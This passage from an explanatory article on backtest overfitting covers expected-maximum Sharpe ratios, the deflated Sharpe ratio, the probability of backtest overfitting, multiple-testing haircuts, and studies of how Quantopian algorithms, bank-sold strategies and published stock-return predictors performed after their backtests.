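Staněk's simulations of M6 showed that random portfolios can score as well as the best real ones when there are enough contestants. A researcher who backtests thousands of versions of a strategy and keeps the best is running the same kind of contest, but readers usually see only the winner. If the winner did best because of chance patterns in the past data, its backtest overstates its future performance. Researchers call this backtest overfitting.

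*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates this with a share price that nobody could forecast. Its program draws random daily returns with an average of zero and turns them into a price history. It then searches for the best way to trade this price once a month. The trading rule has four settings: the business day to enter the market, the number of days to hold the position, the loss at which to exit early, and whether to buy or short. The program tries every combination, keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, and runs it on new random prices.

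The settings listed in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gave the program 22 × 20 × 23 × 2 = 20,240 combinations to choose from. In the main example, the winning combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample and -0.18 out-of-sample. Across 400 runs with different random prices, the in-sample ratios centred on 0.9 and the out-of-sample ratios on zero.

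The 2016 paper also describes a tool that searches over forecasting equations instead of dates. It tries to predict random returns from sums, powers and products of earlier ones, and the Sharpe ratios it finds tend to be even higher. Both tools show how easily a search can overfit, but not how often researchers publish overfitted results. The later performance of real strategies is better evidence of how often that happens.

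### The best result that luck can produce

Suppose a researcher tests N independent strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. With y years of data, each estimated ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y. Most of the estimates will be close to zero, but the researcher picks the highest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for its expected value:

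expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1 ÷ √y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets is the number of standard errors by which the luckiest strategy is expected to exceed zero. Its first term uses the level that one strategy in N exceeds on average, and its second term allows for the highest of the N results sometimes being far above that level.

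For 45 strategies, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 2.01 and 2.40, so the part in brackets is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Five years of data give a standard error of 1/√5 = 0.447. The expected best Sharpe ratio is 2.24 × 0.447 = 1.00, even though none of the strategies has any skill.

When a researcher tries 45 unskilled strategies on five years of data, the best ratio averages 1.00, but the chance that at least one strategy reaches 1 is about 44 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 235 strategies. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the case in calling a ratio of 1 "almost guaranteed" for a researcher who tries more than 45.

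Even 235 is a small number for a computer search. A rule with seven yes-or-no settings has 2⁷ = 128 versions. If their results were independent, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

### How long a backtest has to be

Solving the formula for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

minimum length in years ≈ (value in square brackets ÷ target Sharpe ratio)²

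The target is the ratio that the best strategy should not reach, on average, by luck alone. For 45 strategies and a target of 1, the result is 2.24², or about five years. A simpler formula, 2 × ln(N) ÷ target², gives an upper limit of 7.6 years in this case.

| Independent strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Minimum length for a target of 1 (years) |
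|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The minimum length grows slowly with the number of strategies tested. Testing a million strategies requires less than five times as much data as testing 45. But a computer can test a million strategies in minutes, while new market data accumulates only in real time.

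A backtest of the minimum length is not enough to show skill. If a researcher tries 45 strategies on five years of data, luck alone would give the best one a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. Evidence of skill requires a higher ratio or a longer record, so Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

An overfitted strategy can also lose money. Bailey and colleagues simulated random price paths, picked the best performer in the first half of the data, and found that its Sharpe ratio averaged about zero in the second half. When they adjusted every path to have the same average return over the full period, the winners lost money in the second half, because a path with a fixed total must give back whatever it gained early on. Prices that drift back towards a long-run level behave similarly. The paper concludes that a good backtest is a sign of future losses when advisers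 ignore overfitting, but that depends on how strongly a strategy's real returns reverse, which the simulations can't establish.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum backtest length assumes normally distributed returns and does not account for how much the strategies' results differed. Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a measure that accounts for both non-normal returns and the differences between strategies' results. Its inputs are the winner's Sharpe ratio, the number of trials (versions tested), the spread of their Sharpe ratios, the length of the record, and the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns.

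The calculation starts with the Sharpe ratio to expect from the luckiest trial. This benchmark is the value in square brackets from the earlier formula, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The next step is the standard error of the winner's ratio, from the formula by Mertens in which large losses and fat tails make the estimate less certain. The last step is

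deflated Sharpe ratio = Z((winner's Sharpe ratio − benchmark) ÷ standard error)

where Z converts a number of standard errors into a probability between 0 and 1.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example in which the best of 100 trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5. The variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials is 0.5. The best trial's returns cover 1,250 trading days and have a skewness of -3 and a kurtosis of 10.

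1. The standard deviation across trials is √0.5 = 0.707. For 100 trials the value in brackets is 2.53, so the benchmark is 0.707 × 2.53 = 1.789.
2. The winner's daily Sharpe ratio is 2.5 ÷ √252 = 0.157. Its standard error is √((1 + 3 × 0.157 + 9/4 × 0.157²) ÷ 1,249) = 0.035, or 0.555 a year.
3. The winner exceeds the benchmark by (2.5 − 1.789) ÷ 0.555 = 1.28 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90.

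This strategy fails the usual standard of 0.95, although few investors would turn down a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years. If the researcher had tested only this strategy, the benchmark would be zero and the result would be above 0.9999. The result would be 0.99 with 10 trials and 0.64 with 1,000.

The spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios matters as much as the number of trials. Over five years, luck alone would give the Sharpe ratios of unskilled strategies a standard deviation of about 0.45. Using that figure instead of 0.707 lowers the benchmark to 1.13 and raises the deflated Sharpe ratio to 0.99. A wider spread can mean that some trials were truly better or worse than others, so including a few terrible strategies makes it harder for the best one to pass.

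A deflated ratio of 0.90 means that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.789 would have a backtested ratio below 2.5 about 90 percent of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has a 90 percent chance of being skilled. The comparison is demanding, because if 100 trials were all unskilled and their ratios followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.707, the best would reach 2.5 only about 2 percent of the time.

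### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) tests the researcher's method of choosing a strategy. If choosing the best past performer is useful, the strategy that performs best on one part of the data should also do well on the rest.

Here are three strategies' returns over four blocks of time, in percent:

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
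|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | -2 | -1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | -1 | 0 | 5 | -1 |

There are six ways to use two blocks for choosing a strategy and the other two for testing it. To keep the example simple, the researcher chooses by total return.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's return in the other two blocks | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | X | -3 | Last |
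| 1 and 3 | X | 0 | Second |
| 1 and 4 | X | -1 | Last |
| 2 and 3 | Z | -2 | Last |
| 2 and 4 | Y | 2 | Last |
| 3 and 4 | Z | -1 | Last |

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which the winner ranks below the median on the other half. Here it is five out of six, or 83 percent. Strategies X and Z each had one exceptional block, and in five of the six divisions one of them won because that block was in the half used for choosing. It then earned nothing or lost money in the other half.

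Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 blocks, which a researcher can split in half in 12,870 ways. They usually choose by Sharpe ratio, but any performance measure works. Every half is for both choosing and testing strategies. The two halves are always the same length, so their results are equally precise. Each block keeps its days in their original order, which preserves patterns shorter than a block.

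If the backtest contains no information, the winner should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the other half, so the probability of backtest overfitting will be about 50 percent. Bailey and colleagues tried the method on about four years of random daily prices, with 8,800 versions of the monthly trading rule. The best version, buying on the 11th business day and holding for four days, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. In an ordinary test of this one strategy, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1 percent, but the probability of backtest overfitting was 55 percent.

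They then created prices with a real pattern by raising the average return on the first five days of each month to a quarter of the daily standard deviation. The best version's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 percent. An investor comparing only the two Sharpe ratios would have had little evidence that the second pattern was real.

Further simulations show how hard it is to find a good strategy among many bad ones. When one strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 was mixed with 99 unskilled ones, the probability of overfitting was between 70 and 80 percent with 1,000 days of data and between 40 and 50 percent with 2,000. When the good strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2, the probability was 10 to 20 percent with 1,000 days and at most 4 percent with 2,000. These simulations somewhat exaggerate the problem because they fixed every strategy's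 Sharpe ratio over the whole record, so an unskilled strategy that was lucky in one half had to be unlucky in the other.

The chosen strategy can still have value when the probability is high. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner on one half will often fall below the median on the other and still make money, as strategy Y did in the example. Even with a low probability, the winner may only be the best of a bad group. Mistakes in the backtests, such as trading costs that are too low, also carry over into the result. Bailey and colleagues warn researchers against lowering the probability by adding hopeless strategies that pull down the median, or by searching for strategies that score well on this measure.

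### Correcting for the number of tests

The reality check, which the econometrician White published in 2000, tests whether the best strategy beats a benchmark after accounting for the search that found it. The researcher creates thousands of artificial histories by resampling the dates of the real one. Each history uses the same dates for every strategy, so strategies that gained and lost together still do. The researcher also subtracts each strategy's actual average return over the benchmark, so that none has a true advantage. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best strategy does at least as well as the best strategy did in the real history.

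Bailey and colleagues consider such corrections valuable for trading rules based on a forecasting equation, but argue that most investment strategies aren't based on one. This objection applies less to the reality check, which can use the strategies' returns directly, however the researcher produced them.

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, express the correction as a lower Sharpe ratio, which they call a haircut. They start with the p-value for a single strategy, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns, it is 0.0008. If the researcher tested 200 independent strategies, the probability that at least one would look that good by luck is

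1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ = 0.15

A strategy tested on its own with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would have a p-value of 0.15. The ratio of 0.75 is therefore only as convincing as a ratio of 0.32 from a single test, a reduction of almost 60 percent.

Many investors halve the Sharpe ratio of any backtest. Harvey and Liu find this too lenient for weak strategies and too harsh for strong ones. In their main results, correcting for multiple tests almost always cuts ratios below 0.4 by more than half, but cuts ratios above 1 by at most a quarter. A very strong result has a p-value so small that it stays small even after a correction for hundreds of tests. The size of the cut also depends on the length of the record. In another of their examples, a ratio of 0.91 from only ten years of data falls to 0.44 after a correction for 100 tests.

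These methods answer different questions and need different data:

| Method | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Is the winner's true ratio above what the luckiest unskilled trial would be expected to show? | Winner's returns, number of trials and spread of their ratios |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Does the winner on one half of the data beat the median strategy on the other? | Returns of every trial |
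| Reality check | Does the winner beat the benchmark after allowing for the search? | Returns of every trial and of the benchmark |
| Harvey and Liu's reduction | What ratio from a single test would be equally convincing? | Winner's ratio, length of record, number of tests and their correlation |

Harvey and Liu's method and the probability of backtest overfitting can give different results for the same set of strategies. Harvey and Liu point out that if every strategy in a group is truly profitable, their method can accept even the weakest. The weakest would rarely look good under the probability of backtest overfitting, because the others outperform it.

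### Strategies that combine several signals

Many strategies combine several signals, such as a company's profitability, debt and earnings growth, into one score. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that the usual corrections can greatly understate the bias in such strategies.

Part of the bias arises even when the researcher uses every signal she tested. Suppose she doesn't know whether high or low values of a signal should predict high returns, and picks whichever direction worked in the past. Every signal then has a positive return in the backtest. Combining the signals keeps the average return but reduces the volatility, because their fluctuations partly cancel out. If k uncorrelated signals each have an average return t standard errors above zero, their combination has an average return t × √k standard errors above zero. Two signals at 1.5 standard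 errors, neither of them significant, combine to 2.1, which passes the usual significance threshold of about 2.

Novy-Marx tested this on American shares from July 1993 to December 2014, using 10,000 sets of random numbers as signals. When he picked the best three of six random signals and combined them, more than half of the resulting strategies had average returns more than two standard errors above zero.

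He also worked out how many single signals a researcher would have to try to get the same bias. His rule of thumb is that combining the best k of n signals is almost as bad as picking the single best of nᵏ. Under this rule, combining the best three of 20 is almost as bad as picking the best of 20³ = 8,000. The more exact figure in his model is 1,250, so the rule overstates the number by a factor of about six. The bias is still similar because the threshold for significance rises slowly with the number of signals tried, from about 4.1 standard errors for 1,250 to 4.5 for 8,000. A correction for 20 tests would set the threshold at only about 3.

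The number grows quickly because the choices multiply. If the researcher divided the 20 signals into three groups and took the best of each, she would be choosing from about 300 combinations, and picking any three of the 20 gives her many more. If she also gives more weight to the signals that worked best, picking the best three of 20 is equivalent to picking the best of 1,810.

Combining signals that work individually can produce a better strategy than any one of them, and Novy-Marx does not object to it. He advises testing what each signal adds and not trusting a group of signals merely because the combination has a good backtest. A machine-learning model avoids this bias if it learns the signs and weights from earlier data and is tested on later data. The bias can return if researchers chose the list of signals by looking at the later years, as Li and colleagues argued about the 94 characteristics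 that Gu and colleagues used.

### Trials that nobody reports

All these corrections depend on the number of trials, which published work almost never discloses, according to Bailey and colleagues. They compare this to a financial adviser who sends 10,240 letters, half predicting that a share will rise and half that it will fall. A month later the adviser does the same with only the 5,120 people who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row and do not know how many others received wrong ones.

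Even the researcher may not know how many strategies have been tried. Abandoned ideas count as trials, and so do other people's attempts on the same data if their successes suggested what to try. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 characteristics and other factors that researchers have tested to explain share returns, and note that thousands more may have gone unpublished.

Readers can still use the formula in reverse to estimate how many unskilled trials would explain a result. Over five years, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1 for about 45 independent trials, 1.5 for about 1,400, and 2 for about 150,000. If the strategy has several adjustable settings, 1,400 trials is quite plausible, so a ratio of 1.5 is little evidence of skill. Because the expected best grows slowly with the number of trials, even a rough guess at that number is much better than assuming there was only one.

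### Trials that overlap

The formula assumes independent trials, but most searches try many small variations of one idea. A rule that buys on the 11th and holds for four days earns almost the same returns as one that holds for five. If the 8,800 versions of the monthly rule had been independent, the expected best ratio over four years would have been about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is the expected best of about 100 independent strategies. One random price series isn't enough to determine how many independent trials the 8,800 versions amount to, but treating them all as independent would clearly be too strict.

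Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which condenses correlated series into a few uncorrelated ones. Researchers can also group similar trials into clusters and count each cluster once. Different methods can give quite different numbers, and a researcher can choose the one that makes the strategy look best. The reality check and the probability of backtest overfitting largely avoid this problem because they use the trials' actual returns, which preserves the correlations, but they work only if the researcher kept the returns of the failed trials.

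### Good strategies that fail

A strict correction prevents false discoveries but also rejects real ones. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a 20-year record has a 61 percent chance of passing an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level. If the researcher tested 300 strategies and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by 300, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

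Harvey and Liu illustrate ways of testing multiple strategies with an example of six, whose p-values are 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Five of them would pass separate tests at the 5 percent level. Only the first passes the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by six. The first two pass Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on.

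Both corrections limit the chance of accepting even one false strategy. A third method, by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, limits the expected share of false strategies among those accepted, and the first four pass. Harvey and Liu prefer it for investment. They compare the stricter methods to the standards for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, whereas an asset manager who holds 20 strategies can tolerate one that is useless.

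### Test data used more than once

The usual defence against overfitting is to hold back some of the data for an out-of-sample test. This works if the researcher tests one strategy once, but the held-back data become in-sample if she keeps revising a failed strategy and retesting it on them. If none of the versions has any skill and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over half after 14 attempts. Harvey and Liu note that outsiders can hardly tell this kind of repeated testing from a true out-of-sample test.

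Testing many candidates at once has the same effect. Of 10,000 independent, unskilled strategies, about 127 will have a Sharpe ratio above 1 in a five-year backtest. On average, between one and two of those will also exceed 1 in the next five years. A researcher who reports only these will seem to have confirmed a discovery.

Holding back data also weakens the search. Harvey and Liu describe a researcher with 1,000 observations who screens 100 strategies. If she screens on half the data, she may discard good strategies that happened to do badly in the shorter period. If she screens on 900 observations, she keeps more of the good strategies but has only 100 observations left to separate them from the lucky ones. They tentatively suggest screening leniently on the first part of the data, then keeping only the strategies that pass both the test on the second part and a correction for multiple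 tests on the whole record.

A live period avoids these problems. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced they would publish its results on new data six months later. But over six months, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has about a one-in-four chance of losing money.

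## What happened to strategies after their backtests ended

One strategy's live record is usually too short to prove much, but researchers can learn more from many strategies at once. Three studies followed algorithms from a trading website, strategies sold by investment banks, and predictors of share returns published in academic journals. On the website, an algorithm's backtested return barely predicted its later return. In the other two groups, typical performance fell by more than half. Overfitting is the most obvious explanation, though competition between investors, a change in markets or bad luck can produce the same decline.

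### 888 algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where users wrote trading algorithms and backtested them on past prices. Four of its employees studied 888 of these algorithms in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016).

The website recorded when a user last edited an algorithm's code. Prices after that date cannot have influenced the code, so the last edit marks the start of the out-of-sample period. Outsiders could therefore check that the developer had not used the test data, which they usually can't do. The researchers could run the unchanged code on the new prices and deduct estimated trading costs, so nobody had to trade the algorithm with real money. The in-sample data began in 2010 and ended between January and June 2015, according to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. The out-of-sample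 data ran from June 2015 to February 2016.

For each performance measure, the researchers checked how much of the variation between algorithms in the second period they could explain with the same measure from the backtest:

| Measure | Later variation explained by the backtest |
|---|---|
| Annual volatility | 67% |
| Maximum drawdown | 34% |
| Sharpe ratio | Under 2.5% |
| Annual return | 1 to 2%, with a slightly negative relation |
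| Calmar ratio | No detectable relation |

Volatility is predictable, as it was in the M6 competition, because volatile holdings tend to stay volatile. Drawdowns depend partly on volatility, so they are somewhat predictable too. The Calmar ratio is harder to predict because it also depends on the return, which is mostly luck over eight months.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtesting a user had done, the further the algorithm's later performance fell short of its backtest, which is what overfitting would produce.

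One user described an extreme case in the online discussion of the paper. He had won Quantopian's first contest with a portfolio chosen by searching the web for lists such as the best-performing stocks of 2013, a year that his backtest covered. He then adjusted one setting to minimize the backtest's drawdown. The algorithm did very well in the one-month contest, then performed very badly as the market declined. Wiecki advised users to run fewer backtests, keep the latest six months of data for a single final test, and discard any idea that fails it.

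### What eight months can reveal

The figure of 2.5 percent sounds damning, but nobody could have predicted these results well. Over eight months, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(8/12), or 1.22, so luck adds 1.22² = 1.5 to the variance of the measured ratios. Suppose that the algorithms' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a variance of 0.25. Somebody who knew every true ratio perfectly could then explain only

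0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1.5) = 14 percent

of the variation in the measured ones.

The backtest ratio is also an estimate, based on about five years of data, and luck adds about 0.2 to its variance. A backtest without overfitting would therefore explain 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.2), or 56 percent, of the variation in true ratios. It would explain about 8 percent of the variation in later results, well above what Wiecki and colleagues found. But if the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would explain less than 2 percent. The weak relation is therefore compatible with either severe overfitting or algorithms that hardly differed in quality. The link between the amount of backtesting and the later shortfall is better evidence of overfitting.

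The researchers also trained machine-learning models to predict the later Sharpe ratio from many features of the backtest, including its volatility and how much the algorithm hedged its positions. On algorithms not used in training, the best model explained 17 percent of the variation. A portfolio of the ten algorithms it ranked highest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the ten with the best backtested ratios.

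An R² of 17 percent is slightly more than perfect knowledge of the true ratios would give in the example. The true ratios may vary a little more than they do in the example, or the model may have learned which kinds of algorithm suited those months, since the held-back algorithms ran over the same months as the ones used for training. If hedged algorithms happened to do well between June 2015 and February 2016, they would have done well in both groups. Only a test on later dates could show whether the model had found a pattern that lasts beyond those months.

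### Strategies sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell strategies that follow fixed rules, such as buying cheap shares or currencies with high interest rates. The bank calculates what the rules would have earned in the past and shows this backtest to pension funds and other large investors. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared such backtests with the strategies' later results, and Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises their study. They started with about 3,000 strategies and selected 215 distinct ones with enough data. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years.

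LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* covers 215 strategies, whose median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. The median decline for individual strategies was 73 percent. Only 18 did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios. Halving the backtested Sharpe ratio, the usual adjustment, would still have overstated live performance for most of the strategies.

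For a single strategy, a fall from 1.20 to 0.31 could be bad luck. With records of these lengths, the difference between the two ratios has a standard error of about 0.56, so the fall is 1.6 standard errors. Bad luck is much harder to accept as an explanation for the whole group. If the backtests had been unbiased and nothing had changed, about half of the strategies would have done at least as well live as in their backtests.

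The most complex strategies, with many trading rules and settings, lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This points to overfitting, and a modest amount of searching is enough to explain the typical fall. If a bank had tried 300 independent versions of a strategy, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the best would have had an expected ratio of about 1.20 in a backtest of this length.

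Some strategies also lost the exposure investors had bought them for. In the backtests, strategies meant to profit from cheap shares moved with the returns on cheap shares, but in the live period this relationship became slightly negative and statistically insignificant. Strategies based on share-price volatility, interest rates and currencies mostly kept their intended exposures.

The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 could also explain the fall. When Suhonen and colleagues compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years, the median fall was 62 percent, and 65 strategies still had negative live ratios. This comparison doesn't avoid the crisis for many of the strategies, because LeCompte counts 96 that went live between 2005 and 2009. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a blog post about the study, treats it as though it does. The shorter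 comparison does show that the result doesn't depend on backtest data from the 1990s.

A follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh, which LeCompte describes in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for 349 bank strategies from 2008 to 2017, and 0.21 for those that traded shares. The return behind the 0.88 was only 0.80 percent a year, which implies a volatility of about 0.9 percent. Such a low volatility suggests a combination of many strategies whose ups and downs largely cancelled out, so the ratio is not comparable with the median of 0.31 for individual strategies.

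Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, followed 1,726 more recent strategies from ten institutions, using data supplied by the asset manager where Liu works. With every strategy adjusted to a volatility of 10 percent, the average return fell from 4.1 percent in the year before launch to 1.0 percent in the year after, equivalent to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. Both studies probably understate the problem, because they include only strategies that a bank chose to launch.

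### Before and after publication

Academic journals have published hundreds of characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well. For each one, researchers know when the original data ended and when other investors could read about the result. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used these dates to separate two causes of the predictors' decline.

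Researchers rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they formed a long-short portfolio from the top and bottom fifths of shares, almost always with equal weights, and followed it until 2013.

| Period | Average length (months) | Average monthly return | Fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 | 0.40% | 26% |
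| After publication | 156 | 0.26% | 58% |

The percentages in the last column come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the averages alone.

Returns can fall after a backtest because statistical bias, including overfitting, inflated the backtested returns. This inflation should disappear as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anybody has read the study. Publication can lower returns further if investors who read the study buy the shares that the predictor favours. Their purchases raise the share prices, which leaves less profit for anyone who buys later.

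McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent fall in returns before publication as an upper limit on statistical bias, and the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication as a lower limit on the effect of informed trading, because some investors read drafts or discover the predictor themselves before it appears in a journal. Of an original return of 0.58 percent a month, at most 0.15 percentage points were bias, at least 0.19 disappeared through informed trading, and about 0.24 remained.

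A predictor that works because shares are mispriced should weaken once other investors know about it, whereas publicity should not change the higher return that investors demand for holding risky shares. The large fall in returns after publication suggests that many of the predictors worked because of mispricing.

McLean and Pontiff compared published and unpublished predictors in the same months because all strategies may have become less profitable over time for reasons unrelated to publication. The estimated fall after publication was still 53 percent.

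The split between the two causes is less certain than the overall decline. Returns were about the same in the first twelve months after the original sample ended, although the end of statistical bias should have lowered them at once. In their 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell by about 10 percent after the sample ended but before publication, and by about 35 percent after publication. The first decline was not statistically significant. Returns fell more after publication than before it in both the draft and the published paper, but the two versions give quite different estimates of the bias.

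In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer calculate about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory, and selected those with returns more than two standard errors from zero. They then matched these ratios to about 200 published predictors over the same original sample periods. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their original return and the computer's ratios kept 51 percent. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the unpublished ratios should have held up better. However, some of them may have been closely related to published predictors, in which case investors who traded on the published ones would have weakened both.

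### Do published predictors hold up?

Researchers disagree about how many of the predictors were ever real. Hou, Xue and Zhang rebuilt 452 of them and reported that about two thirds missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt about 200 and reproduced nearly all of the original results. According to Liu's summary, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and concluded that most hold up.

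Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Chen and Zimmermann followed the original studies' procedures, which often give tiny companies the same weight as large ones. A replication of this kind can succeed by repeating a procedure that few investors could use. Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted companies by market value and limited the influence of the smallest ones, which weakens many predictors. They also included variables that the original studies had not presented as strong predictors. A predictor can therefore fail in their replication because they tested a stricter claim than the original study made.

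Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also evaluate the predictors together instead of one at a time. Their method pulls each estimated return towards zero and also uses the evidence from related predictors. For example, a predictor whose return is 1.5 standard errors above zero fails the usual test on its own. But if most similar predictors have positive returns, and so does the same predictor in other countries, its true return is more likely to be small and positive than zero. This conclusion depends on the assumption that one predictor's return is evidence about the returns of related ones.

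Results from other countries offer a fairly independent check, since a pattern that appeared by chance in American data should not recur in Japan. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) took predictors discovered in American data and tested them on foreign shares. The average Sharpe ratio at first seemed to fall by about 90 percent. But foreign markets have fewer shares, so portfolios there are less diversified, and an equally good predictor will have a lower Sharpe ratio. After the researchers adjusted for this, the falls were between 25 and 50 percent. Overfitting could explain some of that decline, but the results are hard to reconcile with most of these predictors being accidents.

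Falck and colleagues also found that in America, among predictors with a reasonable original result, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43 percent on average after publication. A line fitted to the original and later ratios had an R² of 67 percent, compared with less than 2.5 percent for the Quantopian algorithms. These predictors had years of later data, which reduces the role of luck, and their original Sharpe ratios varied widely. Both tend to raise R².

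A predictor can be real without being useful to most investors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, show this with Chen and Zimmermann's data. They split the record at the end of 2005 and repeated the analysis without the smallest companies, keeping only shares among the 3,000 largest that also belonged to the top 90 percent of total market value. These are the median long-short returns per month:

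| Period | All shares | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The first cell resembles the conditions of the original studies, and 99 percent of its predictors had positive returns. The last cell is closer to what a large fund could trade, and its median return was less than 1 percent a year before costs. Both sides of the debate can cite the table, depending on which cell they consider relevant.

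Chen and Welch also test whether the best survivors are better than the rest. They divide each predictor's return by its standard error to get its t-statistic. If all predictors had the same true return, luck alone would give these t-statistics a variance of about 1. For larger companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so only 8 percent of it (1 − 1/1.09) reflects differences in true return. They multiply every return by this share, which reduces the best one from 0.66 to about 0.06 percent a month.

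This correction is a good reason not to simply pick the best surviving predictor, but it goes too far as an estimate of what the predictors earn. The formula pulls every estimate towards zero, yet a variance near 1 shows only that the predictors hardly differ from one another, not that their average is zero. An estimate close to the median of 0.07 percent for every predictor would fit the same evidence.

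### Alphas that investors could not have captured in real time

A predictor that keeps a positive alpha after publication may still not have helped an investor who read about it. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) point out in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* that alpha measures how much a strategy could improve a portfolio if the investor combined it with the market in the best proportions. The usual regression estimates those proportions from the same post-publication returns it evaluates, but an investor has to choose them before seeing those returns.

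Suppose the market has an excess return of 8 percent a year and a volatility of 16 percent, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.50. Before publication, a long-short strategy also returned 8 percent, with a volatility of 10 percent and no correlation with the market. The mix with the highest Sharpe ratio would have put 72 percent into the strategy. After publication, the strategy's return falls to 2 percent. It still has a positive alpha, and an investor who knew the new return could reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.54. But an investor who keeps 72 percent in the strategy gets 0.43, which is worse than holding the market alone.

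Gonçalves and colleagues tested this with 177 predictors. For each one, they calculated the best mix from data through the publication year and applied it to later years. By the usual regression, the average alpha after publication was 9.4 standard errors above zero. With the mix chosen in advance, it was only 0.4 standard errors above zero, and almost half of the predictors had negative alphas. The median best weight on the strategy fell from 62 percent before publication to 36 percent afterwards, so investors who relied on the old data would typically have put too much into it.

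This hindsight differs from the hindsight in Gu and colleagues' list of characteristics. An investor who correctly guessed that a predictor would keep working could still have lost money by betting too much on it.

A cautious investor could have done better than these results suggest. In the example, putting 20 percent into the strategy after its return fell would have raised the Sharpe ratio to about 0.52. Gonçalves and colleagues tried several ways to make the investor more cautious, including allowing for the average decline of earlier predictors, but the average alpha stayed close to zero. They got much better results when the investor began by believing that most alphas are within about one percentage point of zero, but an investor relying on the record of earlier predictors would have expected a much wider range.

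Investors can earn positive alphas out of sample by combining many predictors and keeping the weights moderate, because mistakes about individual predictors partly cancel out.

### Trading costs

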